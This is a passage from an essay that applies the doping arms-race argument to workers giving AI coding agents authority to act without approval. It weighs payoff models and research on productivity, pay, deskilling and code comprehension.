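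When *b* is 6, universal adoption leaves everyone 1 point better off than no adoption, so there is no trap. But a worker who abstains alone still loses 6 points. If a loss of that size means losing the job, adoption is effectively compulsory even though it benefits the team. A worker can therefore be right to complain of having no choice, even if the change has been good for colleagues.

Workers on real teams differ, but the example treats them all alike, as Schelling's basic model does. Suppose *b* is 6 and one worker minds handing over authority more than the others do, and so loses 8 by it instead of 5. If everyone else adopts, this worker gets −2 by adopting and −6 by abstaining. The worker therefore adopts and ends up worse off than if nobody had, while each colleague gains 1. Most of the team wouldn't want a ban, and Chwang's argument wouldn't support one for this worker's sake.

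Partial agreements are fragile and need some way to stop people from leaving. If seven workers in a team of eleven with *b* = 2 agree to keep their approvals, each of them gets −2.4, because four of their ten colleagues have adopted. This is still better than the −3 of universal adoption, but the four outsiders get 1.2 each. Any member of the agreement could gain 3 points by leaving it, and once two had left, the remaining five would be worse off than if everyone had adopted.

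### A temporary mandate with lasting effects

Competition can also sustain a practice that it would not have started. Let *b* be 1, *c* be 5 and *p* be 3. A worker who adopts alone gets −1, so nobody begins. Suppose that abstainers lose a further 10 points once more than half their colleagues have adopted. This could happen because the manager raises everyone's target, as the sticker designers' management did, or because the company stops allowing time for review.

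If everyone has adopted, each worker gets −4, but a worker who stops alone gets −13. So nobody stops, just as nobody would have begun. If an employer orders the whole team to adopt for three months and then withdraws the order, everyone continues because of competitive pressure, which has replaced the mandate. Each worker stays at −4 but would have been at 0 if the order had never come.

Schelling calls this a dual equilibrium, in which people can get stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes because each waits for the others to move. It is easier to escape than the trap with *b* = 2. If a little more than half of the team went back to approvals together, the extra penalty would disappear and the rest would have a reason to follow. Nobody would then gain by giving up approvals again, so the team would need to coordinate only once and would not need permanent enforcement.

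The sales staff at the online education company kept using their AI tool after the requirement ended, as this version of the example would predict. But they may simply have found the tool useful, and their case involves using AI rather than handing authority to it.

### Choosing how much authority to hand over

Workers can approve some of an agent's actions and let it take others without approval. Let *a* be the autonomy level a worker gives an agent, from 0 (the worker approves every action) to 1 (the worker approves none). The absolute gain is 4*a* and the loss is 4*a*², so the first steps, such as letting the agent run tests, add much more gain than loss, while the last steps add more loss than gain. The positional part is 4 times the difference between the worker's level and the team's average.

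If everyone chooses the same level, the positional part is zero and each worker gets 4*a* − 4*a*². This is highest at *a* = 0.5, where everyone gets 1. But a worker who moves from 0.5 to 1 while the others stay at 0.5 gets 2, so each has a reason to move to 1. Once everyone is at 1, they all get 0, the same as if they all approved every action themselves. A worker who then returns to 0.5 alone gets −1.

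Competition wastes the whole benefit here, and so would a ban on autonomy. The best rule for this team would cap autonomy halfway up the scale.

Chwang considers the similar question of whether to allow small doses of a drug, which may be fairly safe. He prefers a total ban because harm increases gradually with the dose, people disagree about where the danger begins, and a league that already tests its athletes can set the limit at zero for almost no extra cost. Small doses also give athletes no advantage if everyone takes them. He might exempt cold medicines, since athletes benefit from getting over a cold even if their rivals do too. Modest autonomy, such as letting an agent run tests without asking, seems closer to cold medicine than to steroids.

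### Competitive pressure in a formal model and an experiment

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) builds competitive pressure into an economic model of AI use. Workers choose what share of the demanding mental steps in their jobs to pass to AI. This share is closer to handing over authority than a count of queries is, but it doesn't measure approvals. A worker whose output *y* falls below the average *ȳ* is penalized, so the payoff is *y* − *χ* max(0, *ȳ* − *y*), where *χ* is the strength of the pressure. That pressure may come from lower pay, a lower ranking or the risk of losing work. Unlike in the worked example above, workers get no bonus for being ahead of the average.

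Meng concludes that workers use more AI than is best for them as a group, for three reasons. Heavy use increases the chance of AI failures that hit everyone at once, leaves fewer people able to check AI's work, and raises the average that others must match.

The model supports the last of these, the arms race, less well than the other two. In the main version, all workers are identical, so they all produce the average and nobody is penalized. Meng therefore solves each worker's choice as if *χ* were zero, and the pressure doesn't affect how much AI anyone uses. A penalty of this kind gives nobody a reason to be the first to use more AI, but it could keep AI use high once it was high, because a worker loses more by dropping below the average than by staying level.

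The pressure has a clearer effect later in the paper, where workers must reach a minimum output to stay in the labour market. If their own skills have declined, they may respond to an AI failure by using more AI, because they don't have time to relearn those skills.

Widespread AI use can also leave people worse off even when they aren't competing with one another. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models pairs of people who share the benefit of a joint product. AI saves each of them effort, but its quality declines as more people use it, because developers train new models on the output of old ones. When the decline is steep and people would have done the task without AI, everyone ends up worse off. So a finding that workers regret the spread of AI wouldn't show that they had been competing.

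*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave under competition by pairing 338 participants online, each playing a company that was developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Choosing Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned them more. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who was ahead at the end won 100 points. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk rose with the number of times they had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

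Participants often chose Unsafe in all three groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Among players who had just chosen Safe against a Safe opponent, being behind was associated with more Unsafe choices, but the result was only just statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

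Whether two players did worse by both choosing Unsafe depended on the risk of a setback. In a single round, two Unsafe players earned 2 points each and two Safe players earned 1 each. Over an average race, counting a shared prize and the chance of a setback, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Many people in the two riskier groups therefore chose an option that would leave both players much worse off if both kept to it.

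This makes it plausible that workers would copy a colleague who began letting an agent act without approval, even if doing so left them somewhat worse off. But the evidence is indirect, because the participants played the role of companies for small stakes, against one opponent whose every move they could see, and none of them used an AI agent.

### Hard training has the same structure

Athletes who train harder force their rivals to train harder too. *The doping dilemma is not the only dilemma in sport* (Haugen, 2023) shows that training and doping are mathematically the same problem. Suppose two equally good athletes compete for a prize, and training takes effort. If neither trains, each has an even chance of winning. If both train, their chances are still even, but both have spent the effort. If only one trains, that athlete wins.

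Training is then the best choice for both whenever the prize is worth more than twice the cost, although both would be better off if neither trained. This is the worked example with *b* = 0 and *p* equal to half the prize. Haugen finds the same structure in better diets, more expensive coaches and faster running shoes.

If a collective action problem were enough to justify banning doping, it would also justify banning training, which hardly anyone wants. At work, the same reasoning would count against learning a new programming language or preparing well for a meeting. This is a serious objection to any argument that relies only on the existence of a collective action problem. Haugen also notes that without such problems sport would have no training and no technical progress, so competition that makes people do things they would rather avoid can have good results.

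Chwang accepts that training is an arms race but gives other reasons for treating it differently from doping. Athletes enjoy some of their training, and spectators would lose interest in players who relied on raw ability. Enforcing a limit would also be expensive and might require a chaperone for every athlete. He thinks limits can make sense where the harm is great enough, and American college sport already restricts practice time to protect students' education. He treats equipment similarly. Lighter bicycle parts cost riders money and don't help any of them to win once everyone has them, but he thinks the harm is too small to matter much.

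The collective action structure therefore shows only that workers may be unable to limit the authority they give AI agents when each acts alone. Whether they should limit it together depends on how much they lose by handing over authority and on the drawbacks of restraint.

Other people would bear part of that loss. Haugen gives the example of oil producers, who could all earn more if they jointly cut production. Their failure to cooperate is a dilemma for them, but it keeps petrol cheap for everyone else. Schelling likewise warns that the people who need to organise may be conspirators trying to form a monopoly. A team that kept its approvals might have calmer work while its clients waited longer and paid more, and the worked example leaves out the clients' losses.

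Haugen doubts that such dilemmas are common outside sport, because profits in a competitive market are small and a prize of more than twice the cost would mean a return of over 100%. That may be true of firms, but a worker can have much more at stake. If a company is about to lay off one of two equally good programmers, the prize is a salary, and most people probably value keeping approvals at far less than half of that.

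### Whether workers would prefer joint restraint

The third step of the argument is that workers would rather all keep their approvals than all give them up. Researchers can test this because it is a claim about what people want. The closest test so far is a 2026 survey of 2,500 knowledge workers in Britain, the United States, Canada, Germany and Spain. Salivio (2026), in *Many workers would remove generative AI, survey finds*, reports that 38% would remove generative AI tools altogether. A quarter said they used AI simply to meet their workload, and 23% used it to keep pace with colleagues.

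The 23% is direct evidence that some workers feel competitive pressure to use AI. The 38% is weaker evidence of a trap than it looks, because the same respondents were enthusiastic about AI in other answers. According to *Tackling the AI-driven ‘white-collar exodus’*, the technology consultancy Adaptavist's own account of the survey, 73% said AI made them more efficient and 67% wanted their organisation to use more of it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 5% wanted both to use more AI at work and to remove it from the world.

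These answers may not contradict each other. Someone can find AI useful at work and still wish it away because of fake videos or cheating in schools, and the question was about removing the tools everywhere, not just at work. Among those who would remove AI, 31% mentioned reduced creativity, 29% misuse, and 28% surveillance and privacy. None of these reasons depends on competition between workers. Respondents also gave up nothing by answering, and people sometimes express a nostalgia they wouldn't make sacrifices for. Only 30% said they preferred working life before generative AI, a smaller share than would abolish it.

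The survey was also about generative AI in general, rather than how much authority agents should have. One programmer might want to keep AI agents but have everyone go back to approving their actions, while another might be glad to let agents run unattended but dislike AI-written emails. The 38% could include either programmer, or neither.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, developed a better test for social media. They asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The offers were real, and the payment method made it in the students' interest to answer honestly. The researchers asked about three situations:

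1. The student quits while everyone else carries on.
2. The student quits, and the researchers also pay all the other participating students at the university to quit.
3. The student chooses whether all participating students, including the student, should quit, and can either ask for money or give some up to make it happen.

TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to quit alone, and Instagram users wanted $47. If the others were quitting too, the averages fell to $40 and $36. But the students were willing to pay an average of $28 to shut down TikTok for everyone and $10 to shut down Instagram. About 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would have been better off if the platform they used did not exist. In the version that Bursztyn and colleagues published in 2025, the platforms' value is still positive by the usual measure but negative once the effects on non-users are counted.

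The students might have paid to shut the platforms down because they disliked technology companies or thought others spent too much time on their phones. To check this, the researchers asked users of map apps the same questions, and those users wanted to keep the apps. The samples were fairly small (291 TikTok users and 230 Instagram users), and many users had declined to take part. The students also had to believe that the platforms might really be shut down, which would happen only if the researchers recruited two thirds of a university's students. On average, participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram.

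The worked example shows why the last question matters. If everyone has adopted, a worker would need 3 points to abstain alone when *b* is 2, and 7 points when *b* is 6. Both workers want to carry on, so an employer who looked only at usage would conclude that both were satisfied. If they could decide for the whole team, the worker with a *b* of 2 would give up as many as 3 points for everyone to stop, while the worker with a *b* of 6 would need 1 point to accept it.

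A workplace version could ask programmers how much they would need to be paid to approve every agent action for four weeks while their colleagues carried on as before. It could then ask what they would pay, or need to be paid, for the whole team to do the same if the manager promised to lower targets to match. Everyone would keep the agents, so the answers would concern how much authority agents have, not whether programmers use AI. The study would have to keep individual answers from the employer, since programmers might otherwise hide a wish to slow down.

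Even then, the programmers would be weighing only the competition within their team. Some might want everyone in the trade to go back to approvals but vote against it in their own company for fear of losing clients to a rival. Measuring that preference would require an offer that also covered rival firms, which a single employer can't make.

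## Whether the gains from AI agents disappear when everyone uses them

The argument for banning doping rests on the premise that a drug gives athletes no competitive advantage once their rivals take it too. If all programmers let their agents run unattended, none gains an advantage over the others either, but the extra software they produce may still be valuable. How far the argument applies to work depends on how much of the gain remains when everyone uses agents this way, and on who gets it.

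### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things that stay scarce however rich a society becomes, such as senior jobs and houses in unspoilt places. Growth can't put everyone in the top tenth of earners, even though it can give everyone more bread. Hirsch compared the pursuit of such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

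Robert Frank, another economist, treats this as a matter of degree. A good is more positional the more its value to people depends on how it compares with what others have. In Frank's examples, most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. Houses are therefore more positional than holidays, and people who compete over houses may give up too much holiday to pay for them.

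A worker's control over an agent's actions is probably more like the holiday. A programmer who likes to know what is happening in the billing software doesn't value that knowledge less because colleagues know just as much about their own software. A place in the team's ranking is more like the house. If Frank is right, programmers who give up control for a higher ranking will tend to give up more than they would if nobody ranked them.

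### A race and a concert

Chwang draws a similar distinction between sport, where rank matters most, and music. A musician who takes a beta-blocker, a prescription drug that steadies the nerves, may win work from other musicians, but listeners would enjoy the better performance just as much if every musician had taken the drug. Chwang therefore accepts that musicians might not want a ban, even if the drug did them some harm and gave none of them an advantage over the others.

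He adds that fans care mainly about rank when the standard is already very high. Similarly, once a report at work is clear enough to act on, further polish may mainly make its author look better than other authors. Readers benefit when AI improves a confusing report, but adding a tenth chart to a clear one may help only the author, and only until colleagues do the same.

### Rank for the worker, results for the customer

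The value of most paid work depends partly on how good it is and partly on how it compares with competitors' work. The table shows what would happen in four cases if AI improved everyone's work equally.

| Work | What the workers gain on one another | What others gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten programmers compete for three promotions | Nothing, since three still get promoted | Better software, if the promotions reward useful work |
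| Fifty freelancers bid for one job | Nothing, since one still gets it | Better-written bids, but no better work on the job itself |
| Radiologists diagnose patients | Nothing | More patients get the right treatment |
| Programmers fix errors in billing software | Nothing | Customers get correct bills |

The workers' column is the same in every row, so each task can be purely positional for the people who do it. The tasks differ in how much the workers' effort is worth to someone else. A patient doesn't care whether the radiologist outperformed a colleague, and it would be hard to defend a hospital that held back a better method to spare its radiologists the competition.

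*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models research assistants who compete for a limited number of PhD places, much as the ten programmers compete for promotions. AI makes all the assistants more productive, so more of them have strong work to show, and each piece of strong work improves their chances less. They can end up worse off even though they produce more.

Wang points to a similar race among economists that began long before AI. Between the 1970s and the early 2010s, submissions to the five leading economics journals nearly doubled while the number of published articles fell. The acceptance rate dropped from about 15% to 6%, and papers became almost three times as long. Some of the extra pages presumably contained useful checks, so readers may have benefited even though authors as a group gained no extra publications.

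Bidding for freelance jobs is the best-documented case. In April 2023 the online marketplace Freelancer.com gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a tool that writes a letter tailored to the job post. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied over 5 million letters for jobs that drew an average of about 50 bids each. Access to the tool raised a freelancer's chance of hearing back from a client by about 5%, though this estimate is not robust. Across the market, the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply fell by 52%. Clients gave more weight to freelancers' reputations, and the study found no change in total hiring or in pay.

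The gain can turn into a loss. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on the same site, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Before AI writing tools spread, a letter tailored one standard deviation better helped a freelancer as much as bidding $26 less, because more able people tended to write better letters. They then simulated a market in which letters reveal nothing about ability. Clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, and the combined benefit to freelancers and clients fell by 1%. The simulation leaves out any help that AI gives with the coding itself.

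These studies are about AI use, but one result also bears on authority. Most freelancers sent the tool's draft with little or no editing. Cui and colleagues found that, for the same freelancer, letters edited for longer were more likely to win the job. When editing time was one standard deviation higher, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is about two thirds of the average chance for AI-assisted letters. This suggests that keeping some control can be a competitive advantage, although freelancers may have edited more carefully when they thought they had a good chance.

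### What parents would pay to keep up

If the gain from a tool depends partly on how its users compare with other people, people may want it more when others have it. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying how many colleagues use AI agents, but *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable experiment with parents of teenagers. The researchers recruited the main sample of 993 US parents online in spring 2025. A second, nearly identical experiment had 999 parents and included Britain and Canada.

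The researchers asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. One in every hundred participants would receive either the subscription or a sum of money drawn at random. Parents who had named a price higher than this sum got the subscription, and the others got the money. Under this rule, parents do best by naming the price at which they would be equally happy with the subscription or the money.

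Each parent named a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers would apply the price for the situation closest to the true share. On average, parents offered $1.83 more for every ten percentage points, or about $11 more at 80% than at 20%, an increase of more than 60%.

The researchers also varied what parents knew about the risks. All parents in the main experiment read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while students are using it. About half, chosen at random, also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI freely later did nearly 20% worse in quantitative reasoning without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children's thinking, but they offered about as much for the subscription as the other parents did. However, about 57% of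 them would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

The doping argument predicts this combination, in which people pay for something they would rather nobody had. The amounts also rose with adoption, whereas in the payoff example the incentive to adopt doesn't depend on how many others have adopted. If workers behaved like these parents, each new adopter would make the remaining workers more eager to adopt, so adoption would accelerate.

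Parents might instead have taken wide use as a sign that the product was good. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues told some other parents that 40% of teenagers used AI and told the rest that 80% did. The higher figure did not significantly change their opinion of the product or their support for a ban. That makes the explanation less likely, but two others remain. Each parent in the main experiment saw all four situations together, which may have encouraged them to raise the price from one to the next. And when 80% of students use AI, teachers may set homework that is hard to do without it, so a parent might pay more even without caring about rank. When parents who wanted a ban but let their child use AI were asked why, about 20% mentioned falling behind, which was the most common reason.

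The fear of falling behind probably carries over from school to work, and warnings may have a similarly weak effect there. Telling programmers that unattended agents could harm their skills might increase support for a team rule without leading many of them to turn approvals back on.

But school is much closer to a race than most jobs are. A student writes an essay on *Macbeth* to learn and to earn a grade, and if AI writes it, there may be little left but the grade. Most jobs produce something other people need, such as working billing software. The parents were also buying a subscription for someone else, while workers usually get the tool from their employer and bear the loss of control themselves. The experiment measured demand for AI, not how much checking students or parents would give up.

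### How much more programmers produce

For programmers, the absolute gain should show up as more or better software. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined Microsoft's usage records with the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many developers in the same period might have been using AI privately.

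Developers who used only autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, made about 40% more commits (saved sets of changes). Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the increase to 140%, and adding agents that complete assigned tasks on their own raised it to 180%. But developers who used all three kinds of tool worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

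Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still have to do after the code exists, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that output *Y* depends equally on code *C* and human effort *H*, and that both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

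*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows why a firm with fast agents might look for savings in the human steps next. The firm then loses more finished work to review than it did when writing the code was slow, and a programmer who insists on review faces more pressure.

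The rise from 140% to 180% is one of the few measurements that approximate the value of handing over authority. It means developers made about a sixth more commits than they did with the other tools alone. But the two kinds of agent don't match exactly with whether developers keep or give up approvals. The researchers count Claude Code among the agents that work alongside people, but developers can also let it run unattended. Even code from the most independent agents needs human review before it becomes part of a project.

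More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. These figures also exclude software that companies build for themselves, such as billing software.

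Other evidence on speed is harder to interpret. In an early 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) began repeating the experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Returning participants took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new ones 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many programmers avoided the experiment or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

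The programmers were reluctant to work without AI even though they were working on their own projects for hourly pay, with no prize for finishing ahead of anyone. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. They apparently got a benefit from AI that would remain if everyone used it, such as less tedium. But METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

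Running several agents at once may save more time, but it makes it hard to approve every step. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) covers seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long their tasks would have taken without AI, which gave time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. Working with more agents at once may explain some of the higher figures. METR treats the figures as a loose upper limit, because people give agents the tasks that agents do best.

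A better agent may not give its user much of a lead. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to a model that scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of them. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with the stronger model, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who upgraded to newer models in 2026 also did not complete significantly more pull requests per week than those who didn't upgrade.

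However, more than 90% of pull requests were already succeeding before the stronger model came out, so the success rate had little room to rise. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, authors had merged 95% of the requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The result is therefore weak evidence about code quality. It also compares two AI models, so it doesn't show what a programmer would lose by going back to approvals.

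### Who keeps the gain

Even a large absolute gain helps workers only if they receive some of it. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working time, about an hour in a 37-hour week. The paper estimated that only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains became higher earnings. At that rate, the average user's pay would rise by 0.1–0.2%.

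The survey covered chatbots in late 2024, so its time savings are out of date for programmers who use agents. The pay results have held up somewhat longer. An update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), extended the records to December 2024 and again found no effect on earnings or hours, ruling out average changes of more than 2%. This was true even of daily users and people who reported large productivity gains. About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other work tasks.

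Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workers who used chatbots with workers who didn't, so they would also have detected a positional gain in pay, with users' earnings rising faster than non-users'. On average, they found no such gain. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who abstained were not yet earning measurably less as a result. This is evidence against strong competitive pressure from chatbots at the time. Agents may differ, and workers can come under pressure to use AI to keep a job or meet a target even if their pay doesn't change.

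The one exception was that users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and users who did so saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's. The researchers suggest that chatbots help people into work for which they lack some expertise. If so, part of the gain is absolute, because the worker can now do something new, but part may be positional, because someone else might otherwise have got the job.

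Workers spent most of the time they saved on more work for their employers. It is unknown whether this raised profits, because the researchers had company accounts only up to 2022. Where firms compete hard on price, customers eventually get much of the gain, as bread buyers do when wheat farmers adopt a new machine. Nobody may have gained much yet from some products, such as apps that took effort to make but that no one downloads.

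High productivity figures don't show that workers are better off for handing authority to AI agents. Suppose a company saves €1,000 a month by letting a programmer's agent run unattended. The programmer gets €20 of that, but would gladly pay €100 a month to keep approving the agent's actions. The programmer may still give up the approvals to avoid falling behind, and would be €80 a month worse off once everyone had done the same. A ban on unattended agents would then benefit the programmers but cost the company and its customers far more. If the company gave the programmers a tenth of the saving, they would break even and have much less reason to want a ban.

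### Competing on what employers can measure

Employers can also make the gain more positional by what they choose to reward. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a contest in which people divide their effort between two kinds of work. Creative work pays off more for abler people, while routine work depends only on effort and on how good the AI is. The employer wants creative work but sees only the total:

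performance = creative output + routine output + chance.

Less able contestants put more effort into routine work when they compete than they would on their own, because it raises their score. Once AI is good enough, everyone relies on routine work, and no one can tell from the scores who is able. Concentrating the rewards on the top performers draws some effort back to creative work, even though higher stakes usually make a race worse.

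The researchers also analysed nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. More skilled contestants used about as many routine techniques as less skilled ones, but about 50% more creative ones. These contests took place before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether scores stop reflecting ability when AI is strong. The model also assumes that AI helps only with routine work, which is doubtful now that agents help to plan and design software.

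The basic problem doesn't depend on that assumption. If a manager counts pull requests, reading every command an agent runs may prevent errors but adds nothing to the count, while running a second agent unattended adds a lot. Programmers would have a reason to stop reading even if the customer wanted them to continue. If the manager also counted the errors that customers reported later, careful supervision could improve a programmer's rank, and the same competition would favour keeping some control.

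### When AI-assisted work looks alike

AI-assisted work can also lose value because there is too much of it. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which people either work unaided and earn according to their skill, or use AI and earn less as more people use it, because AI users produce similar results.

Suppose unaided work pays 100 and skills stay constant. AI-assisted work pays the first user 110, but its pay falls steadily as more people adopt AI, reaching 85 if everyone does. People switch to AI until it no longer pays more than unaided work, which happens at 40% adoption (110 − 0.4 × 25 = 100). Everyone then earns 100, as they did before AI, so the whole gain has disappeared even though most people never adopted AI.

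Frigerio and colleagues add that people who rely on AI may gradually lose skill, which makes going back to unaided work less attractive. If this effect outweighs the crowding, a population can get stuck with high AI use. People who keep working unaided for long periods weaken this tendency because they retain their skill.

Crowding matters most where the value of work depends on standing out, as with a cartoon sticker or an advertising slogan. It matters much less for a diagnosis or a corrected bill, because a correct diagnosis is just as useful when another hospital reaches the same one, and a customer loses nothing when other customers' bills are also correct.

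Unassisted work may gain value as AI-assisted work becomes common, but only if buyers can recognise it. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models valued good human-written letters more. On Freelancer.com, clients couldn't see who had used the site's tool, and tailoring lost value even in letters written without the tool. A programmer who approves every step an agent takes has the same problem, because the finished code may look exactly like code from an unattended agent. The programmer would have to prove the supervision before a client would pay extra for it.

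## What workers lose when they hand over decisions

Even if unattended agents give programmers no lasting advantage over one another, programmers have little reason to want a ban unless handing over authority also harms them. Athletes who dope risk damaging their bodies, but a programmer who stops approving an agent's commands suffers no injury and may be glad to stop getting the prompts.

Workers could still lose skill, understanding of their own work, or control over their pace and workload, or be held responsible for things they don't control. Any of these losses might come from using AI at all, rather than from giving up the power to approve what it does. The cause matters for policy. If a programmer loses skill because an agent writes the code, requiring the programmer to approve every command won't restore it.

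### Skill

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed cancer specialists through their first year with an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans. The study involved 42 doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (the staff who design the plans) at a North American hospital system. By the usual measures the AI was a success, cutting planning time by 15% and slightly improving the plans.

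After a few months, some of the staff became uneasy. A dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had got slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the AI, they managed it but took longer than they used to.

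This evidence consists mostly of self-reports, plus one informal exercise, and the study had no comparison group. It is still useful here because the clinicians kept the authority to approve plans. They could review and adjust every plan the AI drafted, yet they felt their skill declining. Practice seems to have helped. One participant made at least one plan a week without the AI, and another ran a weekly bet in which the team guessed the AI's output before seeing it.

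The numbers are firmer for colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the video and the doctor decides what to do about them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. According to the review, the season or a change in the mix of patients might explain the drop.

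*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such decline. In the trial, 13 doctors performed about 5,000 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were about the same at the end as at the start.

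The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31%, with a margin of error from 11% to 47%. For experienced doctors in Norway, the margin runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A modest loss of skill would fit both results, though the studies counted different kinds of growth.

AI can also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that training with AI improved the quality of six doctors' later colonoscopies. Among programmers, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had made the rosters of elite student competitions. The paper attributes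 this difference to whether people use AI in place of practice or alongside it. However, the evidence is only correlational, and weaker programmers may rely on AI more.

These studies suggest that skill depends on doing the work, though none of them compares people who approve an AI's actions with people who don't. A programmer who approves every command gets some practice at judging commands, but hardly any more practice at writing code than a colleague whose agent runs unattended.

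### Understanding one's own work

Even a skilled programmer may not know how last month's changes to the billing software work, which becomes a problem when a customer disputes an invoice. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) directly tested this kind of understanding in 54 computer science students, who built a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their files, and the other used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

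Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular line changed. They could see only the snippets of code included in the questions. The agent users had built more accurate games in less time, but they did much worse on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The students also added features to their games without an agent. The groups did about equally well on this task, because the agent users started from better code but understood it less.

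The agent proposed each edit for the student to accept or reject, so the researchers could also see how closely students reviewed its work:

| How students accepted the agent's edits | Students | Correct answers about their code | Score on an earlier skills quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the next request without reviewing | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Accepted all edits at once | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

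Few studies come closer to separating the effect of using an agent from the effect of giving up approval of its work, and this one suggests that careful approval preserves some understanding. But the groups are tiny, some students appear in more than one row, and those who approved the agent's work file by file already knew more about web programming. Even they scored below the average of the students who wrote their own code.

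The agent users recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent. One rarely reviewed its edits despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". The participants received course credit and weren't competing with anyone, so convenience was apparently enough to make them stop reading the edits.

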